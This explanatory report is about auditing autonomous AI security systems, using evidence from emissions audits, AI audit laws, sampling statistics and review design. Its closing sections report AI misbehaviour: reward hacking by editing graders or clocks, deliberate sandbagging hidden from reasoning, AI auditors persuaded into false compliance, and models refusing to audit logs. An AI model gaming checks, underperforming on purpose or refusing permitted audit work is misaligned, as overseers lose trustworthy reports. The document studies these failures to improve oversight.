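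Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions on three visits a year. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

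The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees
- independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically ten days later
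- in the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'

Under the pay formula, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed the same:

0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000 = 45,000

To compare the two systems, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants that had kept the old system. At those plants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a reduction of about 80 per cent.

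Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system, where the client could no longer choose its auditor, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Plants had reason to worry about an honest report, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits.

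### How far the Gujarat result transfers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They think the parts depend on one another. A higher fee without rechecks could raise the auditor's income without improving the audits, and rechecks do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients.

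Pollution is easier to check than a closed alert, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, whereas two intrusion specialists may disagree about a login. But if the company has kept the record of alert 20417, a second specialist can examine exactly what the first one did, while a factory's emissions can change in ten days.

Random assignment needs plenty of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. AI has far fewer. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects a shortage of qualified candidates because accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. If only five organisations can do the work, a developer will soon get the same auditor again, however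 auditors are assigned.

Gujarat's incentive problem is probably the part that applies best to security audits, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a similar reason to be lenient. Better incentives might have less effect, though, since few security auditors are likely to be as unreliable as Gujarat's were. A single company can copy much of the remedy. Its board can choose the auditor and fix the fee in advance, without involving the security team. It can also pay a second specialist to recheck 40 of every 200 closures the auditor examined, without telling the auditor which ones.

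AVERI has tried to limit its dependence on clients. According to MINT Lab, it took no payment for the Google pilot and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, but accepts free use of their models. For larger-scale auditing, Brundage has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, or pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

### Laws and accords

No US measure in the table below requires an ordinary company to audit an autonomous system that defends its network. The Illinois measure comes closest to a general audit duty, but it applies only to the largest AI developers.

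| Measure | Who needs an audit | Who performs it | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their group had annual revenue above $500 million | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The Act's section on safety frameworks and reports, including the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; the scheme is voluntary | Verification organisations that the state qualifies; auditors on a state register | Compliance with state law |
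| White House accord | The companies that signed | An external auditor | Apparently the companies' internal controls |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions | An independent auditor | Required statistics by sex, race and ethnicity, with no pass mark |

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring an annual audit. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

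Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must receive all reasonably necessary material, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

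The audit covers only one section of the Act. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so an auditor could give a developer a clean report without checking whether it had met that duty. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a developer could comply fully even if its model missed nine ordinary intrusions a month.

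California is building up a supply of AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and signed AB 1405 with it. Under SB 813, a state agency qualifies and regulates the verification organisations. A news report on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the system of third-party review as voluntary. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405's auditor register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

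On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

New York City has the longest record of the four, having enforced its law since July 2023. The law requires employers to publish a summary of the results of a recent bias audit before using a covered tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The compliance rate is unknown because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered, and outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

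The city's enforcement relied largely on complaints, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the responsible department had received two complaints in about two years. The department found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

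### Do mandatory audits become paperwork?

Critics of mandatory audits can point to New York and Gujarat. In New York, many employers published nothing and the city hardly noticed. In Gujarat, about 70 per cent of the plants filed reports, but the regulator trusted them so little that its reviews were mostly a formality. Worthless reports may be worse than none, because they cost money and reassure people.

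But Gujarat is also the best evidence against the critics, because the obligation alone didn't make the audits useless. Audits were mandatory in both halves of the experiment, with the same pollution limits and many of the same audit firms. Reports were far more honest, and factories cleaner, in the half where plants didn't choose their auditors and someone rechecked the readings.

By that measure, Illinois has fixed only part of the problem. Its law bars developers from tying the auditor's fee to the result and bans financial interests between the two. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. The law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work, and even the state is entitled only to a redacted report.

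The Illinois audits could still turn out better than Gujarat's old ones, because each lead auditor must sign the report, and journalists and rival researchers will read the published version more closely than anyone read the emissions figures from Gujarat's textile plants. Nobody can test this before the first reports appear in 2028. Legislators who don't want to wait could add random rechecks by a second auditor, which would need fewer qualified firms than assigning every auditor at random.

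## Selecting which decisions to examine

Even an auditor with full access to the security system's records can't read them all. If a specialist needs ten minutes to judge whether closing an alert was right, reviewing a month's 90,000 closures would take 15,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about a hundred people. The auditor therefore has to choose which closures to review, and if the selection is poor, they can miss every attack no matter how carefully they read.

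### Checking rules on every decision

Software can check structural rules against the recorded fields of all 90,000 closures and 900 isolations overnight, so auditors don't need to sample decisions for these rules, and a sample could miss violations.

Whether an alert was harmless is a matter of judgement, so people have to review a sample of the closures, but some closures are too important to risk missing. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard for auditors of companies listed in the US, tells them to examine individually any items for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and to sample from the rest. For the security system, the alerts to examine individually might be those about the backup server and about accounts that control the whole network. If there are 200 of these a month, reading them all takes about 33 hours.

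The auditor should draw the sample from the sensors' list of alerts, since the system's own log may be incomplete. AS 2315 describes the same approach for financial accounts, where an accountant looking for purchases that a company left out of its books might start from later payments.

Some of the sampled alerts will have missing data. If auditors replaced them with the next ones on the list, a company could improve its results by losing the evidence about its worst decisions. Accountants who test a control under AS 2315 ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a deviation.

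### How many closures to examine

Suppose that a share p of all closures is wrong. A closure picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n closures are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as n is small compared with the total. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong closure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this to be at least 95 per cent, (1 − p)ⁿ can be at most 0.05, so

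n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 1 per cent of closures are wrong, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the auditor needs 299. For small p, 3/p gives nearly the same answer.

| Share of closures that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Same, if reviewers recognise half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The table can also be read in reverse. If 299 randomly chosen closures contain no failure, the auditor can report with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of closures are wrong, because a clean sample would be unlikely at any higher rate. With 2,995 clean closures, the limit is 0.1 per cent. AS 2315 uses similar arithmetic in an example that accepts 60 items without a deviation as evidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent. At a true rate of 5 per cent, all 60 items would be clean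 only 4.6 per cent of the time. If the sample in that example had two deviations, it would not support the same conclusion.

The number of closures hardly affects the sample size needed, unless that number is very small. A company with nine million closures a month would also need to review 299 to support an error rate below 1 per cent. The formula overstates the sample needed in the table's last row, because that sample is a large share of all closures. If nine of 90,000 closures are wrong, a sample of about 25,500 is enough, though a company is unlikely to review that many.

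The last column allows for reviewer sensitivity, the share of truly wrong decisions that a reviewer recognises as wrong when shown them. If that share is s, a randomly chosen closure leads to a finding with probability p × s, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If reviewers' sensitivity is 50 per cent, the required sample doubles from 2,995 closures to 5,990. If it is zero, no sample is large enough. AS 2315 similarly says that auditors who fail to recognise errors in the documents they examine would miss them even if they examined every document. The wording in force until mid-December 2026 adds that proper planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic for intrusions, because a good intruder tries to look like an ordinary employee. The company has to measure its reviewers' sensitivity before it can rely on any of these sample sizes.

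### When only 20 closures in 90,000 are wrong

Suppose the system had a bad month and missed 20 attacks. The auditor examines 900 closures at random, which is 1 per cent of the total and takes 150 hours. Each missed attack has a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the chance that it includes at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Four times out of five, the auditor works for a month and finds no failures. Raising the probability of finding one to 95 per cent would require examining about 12,500 closures.

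It helps to know where to look. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed attacks are among 3,000 high-risk closures, such as logins from new countries to accounts with wide permissions. If the auditor draws the same 900 from this group, each of the 15 has a 30 per cent chance of selection, and the chance of including at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.995

Even if reviewers recognise only half the attacks they see, they have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with about 10 per cent for the random sample.

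But the company guesses which closures are high-risk, based on attacks it already knows about. An intruder with a new method may trigger only alerts that everyone considers routine. If the auditor never examines those, the auditor learns nothing about 97 per cent of the closures, even when the audit finds no errors, and an intruder who learns how the company picks its sample can avoid being included in it.

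The auditor could therefore take 600 closures from the high-risk group and 300 from the other 87,000. The chance of including at least one of the 15 attacks falls only from 99.5 to 96.5 per cent. The 300 have less than a 2 per cent chance of including any of the remaining five attacks, and even if all 300 were closed correctly, there could still be as many as 870 wrong closures in that group. But they can reveal more common errors: if a faulty rule made the system wrongly close 2 per cent of routine alerts, the 300 would almost certainly include an example.

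### Weighting the results

Suppose the reviewers find three missed attacks, all in the high-risk group. Applying the sample's overall rate of three in 900 to all 90,000 closures would give an estimate of 300 missed attacks. This is about twenty times too high, because the auditor deliberately took most of the sample from the group with the most attacks.

| Group | Closures | Examined | Closures each one represents | Attacks found | Estimated total |
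|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 3,000 | 600 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Other | 87,000 | 300 | 290 | 0 | 0 (up to about 870 possible) |

The auditor has to estimate the errors in each group separately and then add the results, as AS 2315 requires. Any errors among the items examined in full are added without being multiplied. More generally, the auditor weights each failure by one divided by its probability of selection. A closure that had no chance of selection can't be weighted, which is another reason to draw at least some from every group.

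A single case can change a weighted estimate sharply. One missed attack among the 300 other closures would count as 290 and raise the estimated total from 15 to 305. The auditor should publish the results for each group with their uncertainty ranges, because a manager who sees only the total will think that security collapsed within a month.

### Sampling after a change

Failures often come in clusters, because a new model or rule can make the system repeat the same mistake all day. Suppose the company installs a new prompt one morning, and it makes the system misjudge 2 per cent of alerts. In the first 16 hours the system closes 2,000 alerts, 40 of them wrongly. A monthly sample of 900 would have only a 33 per cent chance of including any of those 40, and the auditor might not read the sample for weeks.

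If the change triggers its own sample, the auditor can draw 149 of those 2,000 closures the next morning and have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the bad ones. The company should draw such a sample whenever it changes the model, prompt, tools, policy or sensors, and whenever the provider's version identifier changes without notice. It can also use software to monitor all decisions for sudden shifts. If the system normally closes 90 per cent of login alerts and closes 97 per cent on a Thursday, someone should look at Thursday's closures even if nobody has reported a change.

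An auditor can combine failure-free samples from several months to support a claim of a lower failure rate, but only if the system stayed much the same over that time.

A missed attack should also trigger a search. The system closed alert 20417 because of an out-of-date calendar entry, so the auditor can pull every other closure that relied only on the calendar. This is probably the quickest way to find more failures, but the auditor has to leave the results out of the estimate for the whole month, having chosen these closures because they looked suspicious.

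Clusters are also a reason not to save time by reading every closure from a single day, since those closures share a prompt, sensors and perhaps an intruder. Lindeman and Stark (2012) note that in election audits, 100 ballots chosen individually can be almost as informative as every ballot from 100 precincts.

### Daily batches

The security company Expel checks a sample of its analysts' work every day. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe the procedure using partly invented figures. In their example, about 500 alerts a day reach analysts, and an inspector examines 20 of them, five of about 30 investigations, and all two or three incidents. Software picks the sample at random from both day and night shifts. The inspector works through a check sheet and corrects and records any defects. The day's work fails the check if there are more than four defects.

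Expel takes its sample sizes from ISO 2859-1, a standard that manufacturers use to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. The edition in force when Expel wrote, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), also covers data, records and administrative procedures. ISO published a new edition in January 2026. The inspector looks up the batch size, chooses one of three general inspection levels, and reads off how many items to examine. Using QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023), which reprints the older edition's figures, an inspector would examine 50, 125 or 200 of a day's 3,000 closures, depending on the level. If a month's 90,000 closures were treated as one batch, the inspector would examine 200, 500 or 800.

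This works well for common defects, such as missing notes or skipped steps, but badly for missed attacks. Finding no errors in 20 alerts supports only the claim that fewer than 14 per cent are wrong. If Expel's limit of four means four bad alerts in 20, a team that mishandled one alert in five would still pass on about 63 per cent of days. Expel's check sheet for incidents also concentrates on whether analysts followed the right process. As with SOC 2 controls, following the process doesn't make their conclusions right. Peters and Hencinski do report practical benefits. For example, inspectors noticed that analysts investigated activity on Amazon's cloud service in different ways, so the company automated that work.

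The standard's rules for switching between levels of inspection may be the more useful part for an autonomous system. When quality gets worse, inspectors have to examine more or stop relying on samples. After a long run of good batches, they may examine less. The rules only work with a continuing series of batches, so they don't suit the first day under a new model. A separate part of the standard, which ISO revised in 2020, covers isolated batches. It starts from the level of bad quality that the buyer most wants to detect.

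### When to stop

An auditor who finds one wrong closure among 299 will want to examine more before reporting. This is reasonable, but it can invalidate the audit's statistics. If 1 per cent of closures are wrong, a batch of 299 will be clean about 5 per cent of the time. An auditor who can discard bad batches and draw up to ten in total will get a clean one about 40 per cent of the time.

Election officials can keep sampling without this problem by using a risk-limiting audit. They draw paper ballots at random until there is strong evidence that the announced winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. Lindeman and Stark define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the announced result is wrong.

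In one version, the auditors keep a score, T, that starts at 1. If the winner reportedly got 60 per cent of the vote, each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 1.18 and each ballot for someone else multiplies it by 0.82. The audit stops when T exceeds 9.9, which gives a risk limit of 10 per cent. If T falls below 0.011, they count every ballot. The audit could stop after 14 ballots if all were for the winner, and it takes about 120 on average if the reported share is right. Lindeman and Stark calculate that roughly 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where 13.7 million people voted.

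The same idea works for closures. Suppose the auditor wants to show that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, and expects the true rate to be about 0.1 per cent. Each correct closure multiplies T by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1. The auditor can stop when T reaches 20, for a risk limit of 5 per cent. With no failures, this takes 332 closures, which is 33 more than the fixed sample of 299, but the auditor can continue after a failure. With one failure, it takes 587.

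If the evidence never becomes strong enough, a full hand count settles an election, but a full review of 90,000 closures would take those hundred people a month. The company could still review all 3,000 high-risk closures, which would take 500 hours. For the rest, the company may have to stop using the system for these decisions until it has found the fault.

This simple score also assumes that every closure has the same chance of selection. Stark (2022) points out in *ALPHA* that BRAVO, the most widely tried method of this type for elections, can't handle separate groups. Statisticians are still extending the approach. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) describes a method in which auditors check several seats at once and use the ballots already seen to choose which seats to draw from next. An auditor could choose between groups of alerts in a similar way.

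*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines a running score with unequal sampling. In its example, an accountant wants to know what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated and has an AI program that predicts which transactions are wrong. The accountant is more likely to draw larger or more suspicious transactions, and corrects each result for its probability of selection. Software keeps a score like T for every possible value of the misstated fraction and rules out a value once its score passes a limit, which is again 20 for 95 per cent confidence. The accountant stops when the remaining values are close enough together.

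The confidence level holds even if the AI's predictions are poor, and one version of the method learns to ignore useless predictions. That matters for the security system because a program that scores closures for suspicion may miss the same attacks the system does. But Shekhar and colleagues designed their method to estimate a fraction to a chosen accuracy. Twenty missed attacks in 90,000 is about 0.02 per cent, so an estimate accurate to within one percentage point would be of no use, and a much more accurate one could require a very large sample.

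Election auditors also make the selection hard to rig. In Merced County, California, in 2011, officials first published how software had interpreted each of 7,120 ballots. Four people then each contributed two digits to a starting number, which a public program used to pick 198 ballots to check. A company can do the same by having the auditor generate the starting number only after receiving a final list of the month's alerts, so the security team can't know in advance which closed alerts someone will review.

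### Michigan's fraud accusations

An audit could have found that something was wrong with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, without any of these refinements. The state's unemployment agency introduced it in October 2013 to process claims and detect fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup until 7 August 2015. FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) that people had to repay their benefits with penalties of up to four times the original amount.

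The state later reviewed the cases, and its figures differ depending on which cases they cover:

| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, flagged by computer and referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often quoted 93 per cent comes from the first batch, which the Associated Press (2017) reported. The other two rows come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Those two rows total about 44,000 reversals in 62,784 cases, or 70 per cent. They exclude another 4,955 cases that people had already settled through appeals.

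A reversal means that the state withdrew the accusation of fraud, but the person may still have had no right to the money. According to the agency, people in most reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat.

Someone could have checked five randomly chosen cases in the first week. If 85 per cent of the computer's findings were wrong, there was a 97 per cent chance that at least three of the five would have been wrong. Even if the five had been drawn only from cases that an investigator had handled, there was a 94 per cent chance that at least one finding would have been wrong.

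The agency also had evidence from a state audit, published in February 2016, which found that judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed. But people who appeal are more likely to have a good case, so an official could have dismissed that figure as unrepresentative more easily than the results from five randomly chosen cases.

Most of the errors also had a common cause. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency gave reasons for 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake. In a sample of ten reversed cases, about seven would have involved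 this rule, and the agency could then have searched for every other case that depended on it.

All of this assumes the reviewers would have recognised a wrong finding. The US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging only afterwards, so a reviewer who followed the agency's rules at the time might have approved all seven. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the person it had accused, and a reviewer who only reread the file would have missed it.

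## Judging whether a decision was right

The reviewer could have settled alert 20417 by phoning the accountant, who would have said she wasn't in Lisbon, so someone else must have logged in. Most closures are harder to judge, because people forget last month's logins and some accounts belong to machines, which can't be asked. But the auditor still needs a correct answer to compare with the system's.

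### What can serve as the right answer

Later events are the most convincing evidence. Once someone had used the accountant's account to open the backup server at three in the morning, there was little doubt that the closure had been wrong. But a month without incident after a closure proves little, because an intruder may be waiting. An auditor who counts every such closure as correct will wrongly include those that missed an attack.

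An analyst can expose some of those with deeper forensic work, such as tracing the address, comparing the device with the ones the accountant normally uses, and searching her machine for an intruder's tools. If this takes half a day per closure, a sample of 900 would take 3,600 hours, so it is practical only for a few doubtful cases.

For the remaining alerts, the auditor has to rely on an expert to judge each one afresh. This takes about ten minutes, but the result is an opinion that a second expert may not share. The audit report should therefore show how many verdicts came from later events, forensic work and expert opinion, and how many cases stayed unresolved.

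### Bad decisions and bad luck

Whether an alert was harmless and whether the system was right to close it are separate questions. Suppose the system had sent a confirmation request to the accountant's phone and received a yes, but the intruder had stolen the phone. Closing the alert would have been reasonable, even though it let an attacker in. Now suppose she really was in Lisbon. The alert was harmless, but the system closed it based on a calendar entry that an intruder could have written.

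Lucky closures like that probably far outnumber missed attacks. Suppose the system closed 200 alerts in September on calendar entries alone, and 199 of those people really were travelling. An auditor who checks only outcomes will find one failure, but one who checks the grounds for each closure will find 200, and the company can change the rule before the next intruder takes advantage of it.

The auditor should record both verdicts because they call for different repairs. A poor decision points to a fault in the prompt or policy, while a reasonable decision that let an attacker in points to missing data. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, a rule blocked the system when it tried to search the accountant's mailbox, so it couldn't have read the cancellation email, but it could still have escalated the alert.

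People find it hard to judge a decision fairly once they know how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described medical decisions to volunteers, who rated the same decision as worse when told the patient had died.

### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

Reviewers should therefore not know the outcome, and they shouldn't know the system's answer either. The review can go like this:

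1. Someone outside the review prepares a file with the alert, the data as it stood that day and the policy in force. The file leaves out the system's verdict, its reasoning and everything that happened later.
2. The reviewer decides whether to close or escalate the alert, and writes down the reason and any missing evidence.
3. The reviewer then sees the system's verdict and explanation. The first answer stays on record, and a reviewer who changes it must name the fact that justified the change.
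4. If the reviewer and the system disagree, a second reviewer decides from the original file, without knowing who gave which answer.
5. The auditor compares the verdicts with later events.

If every file is about an alert the system closed, the reviewers know the system's answer before they start, so some files have to be about alerts it escalated.

The evidence can also reveal the system's decision. The calendar entry is in the file only because the system looked for it, and a reviewer who sees a trip to Lisbon and little else will be inclined to close the alert. Reviewers should be able to ask for other data from that day, such as whether the accountant's badge opened the office door.

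A second reviewer who sees only the cases where the first reviewer and the system disagreed will never find the ones where they agreed on a wrong answer. The second reviewer should also get a random sample of the agreed cases.

All this takes more work than showing the reviewer the system's verdict and asking whether it looks right, but experts who see a machine's answer first can do much worse when that answer is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to about 45 per cent.

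An agent's explanation may have a similar effect. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used FRAM to model a generic AI company whose agents write code. FRAM is a safety engineering method that looks for ways in which ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a failure. In the model, the human reviewer receives the agent's code and explanation together. They argue that the explanation sets the reviewer's expectations, so the reviewer confirms what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. They expect this to happen even to careful reviewers with plenty of time.

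Carlucci and colleagues built the model from public documents, without observing any reviewers, and a language model helped suggest some of what could go wrong. They acknowledge that measuring the effect would require data that only the developers have. Their analysis is a good reason to hide the explanation at first, but it can't show how many errors that would prevent.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

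Even a reviewer who hasn't seen the system's answer may be bad at recognising intrusions. To measure how often reviewers catch real intrusions, the company needs cases whose answers it already knows. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes the same problem in research on AI models. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective so that they could judge whether the teams auditing it had found the right one.

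The company can take the files on confirmed attacks from earlier years, change the names, dates and addresses, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. It can also have its own testers log in to a colleague's account from abroad, with permission, and check how the reviewers judge the resulting alert. The reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones.

If they recognise 27 of 30 planted attacks, their estimated sensitivity is 90 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98 per cent. If they recognise 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82 to 95 per cent.

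The company also has to plant harmless cases, since a reviewer could catch every attack by calling everything an attack. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem in an AI auditor trained to question other models and find behaviours planted in their instructions. Under simple scoring, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared pairs of investigations, but they still had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low.

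Alerts that the security system closed and nobody checked can't serve as the harmless cases, because one of them may be a missed attack. The company would then mark down the only reviewer who noticed it. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem in software. Agents write more and more of the tests and documentation that people later use to judge the agents' work, so any consistent bias in the agents becomes part of the standard.

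Planted attacks also use only methods that somebody already understands, so a reviewer who recognises 90 per cent of them will probably recognise a smaller share of next year's attacks.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Comparing two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many real failures both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and then checking how many of the next catch have marks.

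Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same closures. After the auditor has thrown out the false alarms, the first has found 12 failures, the second has found 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of all failures, and found 10, there must be about 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different failures, so about four remain unseen.

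The estimate is unstable because the numbers are so small. If the reviewers had found only four failures in common, it would be 30, and if they had found none in common, there would be no estimate. The estimate also covers only the closures that both reviewers read.

The bigger problem is that the method assumes the two reviewers' successes are independent. They usually aren't, because a failure that is obvious to one reviewer is likely to be obvious to the other. Suppose there are 30 failures. Ten are obvious, and each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The other 20 are subtle, and the chance is only 10 per cent. Each reviewer will find about 11 failures, and about eight will be on both lists. The method will then estimate a total of about 15 failures, only one more than the 14 the reviewers found between them, when they have missed 16.

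If both reviewers learned on the same course that a calendar entry explains a foreign login, both will miss attacks where such an entry seems to explain the login, and the estimate won't include those attacks. The company should therefore pick reviewers with different backgrounds and treat the estimate as a minimum. However, the estimate will be too high if the reviewers specialise, for example if one mostly recognises stolen passwords and the other malicious software, because they will share few findings.

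### AI models as auditors

An AI model could probably read all 90,000 closures in a night, so companies will want to use one. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well current models recognise misconduct in other agents' logs. They used MALT, a dataset of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. METR (2025) assembled the dataset and had people check 2,690 of the records.

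The records include two main types of misconduct. In reward hacking, an agent tries to get a good score by breaking or evading the rules of the task. For example, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that could solve a programming problem, but instead changed the grading software to pass every answer. All the auditor models recognised this. In sandbagging, an agent deliberately performs worse than it can. METR found no natural examples of the most serious sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do it and then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning.

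In METR's setup, the auditor gives each record a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers choose the score that triggers a flag. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more records that contain none. METR estimated that its staff could handle false flags on about 5 per cent of the records without misconduct. At that rate, its best auditors in 2025 caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging.

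Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports 98 per cent for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71 to 81 per cent for sandbagging.

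Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the job. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that they could compare the results. If a company's AI auditor refuses to read a log, the company has to count that log as unread rather than clean.

These rates may be too optimistic for real work. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that an agent could hide its behaviour better. It had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so small differences between auditors mean little. Its auditors also missed some blatant cases. One agent, asked to make a program faster, changed the clock so that the grader measured only a thousandth of the elapsed time. The auditor, o4-mini, gave the record a score of 0 and praised the agent's legitimate improvements.

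Hall and Thompson conclude that current models aren't good enough when an auditor must catch nearly every case, because they then raise too many false alarms. OpenTools reports three false alarms for every two real catches. However, Hall and Thompson consider the models extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

### Letting the system explain itself

AI auditors can also accept an agent's account too readily. When METR (2026) investigated the Hugging Face attack, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose record it was reading, according to a passage that Hall and Thompson quote.

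In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, published in Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan tested a related weakness. He set up 150 cases in which one AI model, the actor, had to justify a decision about a purchase, an exception to access rules or the release of an AI model. The actor always had some evidence, but never quite enough to satisfy the policy. A second model, the auditor, gave a private verdict. In most cases the actor could then reply, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

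In one case, a model passed its overall test but performed badly for some small businesses, and the policy required the company to disclose or fix this weakness. The auditor noticed the gap. The actor conceded that its evidence was incomplete but argued that the company could release the model if it disclosed the weakness and did more testing later.

Krishnan found that in 12 per cent of cases, the auditor started out suspicious, received no new evidence and still ended up reporting compliance, with or without caveats. When the actor could not reply, the auditor did not wrongly report compliance in any of 25 cases. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept polished explanations as evidence reduced the rate from 12 per cent to 4 per cent. The remaining failures were all in cases about releasing a model. In most of them, the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and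 aim its reply at the open question.

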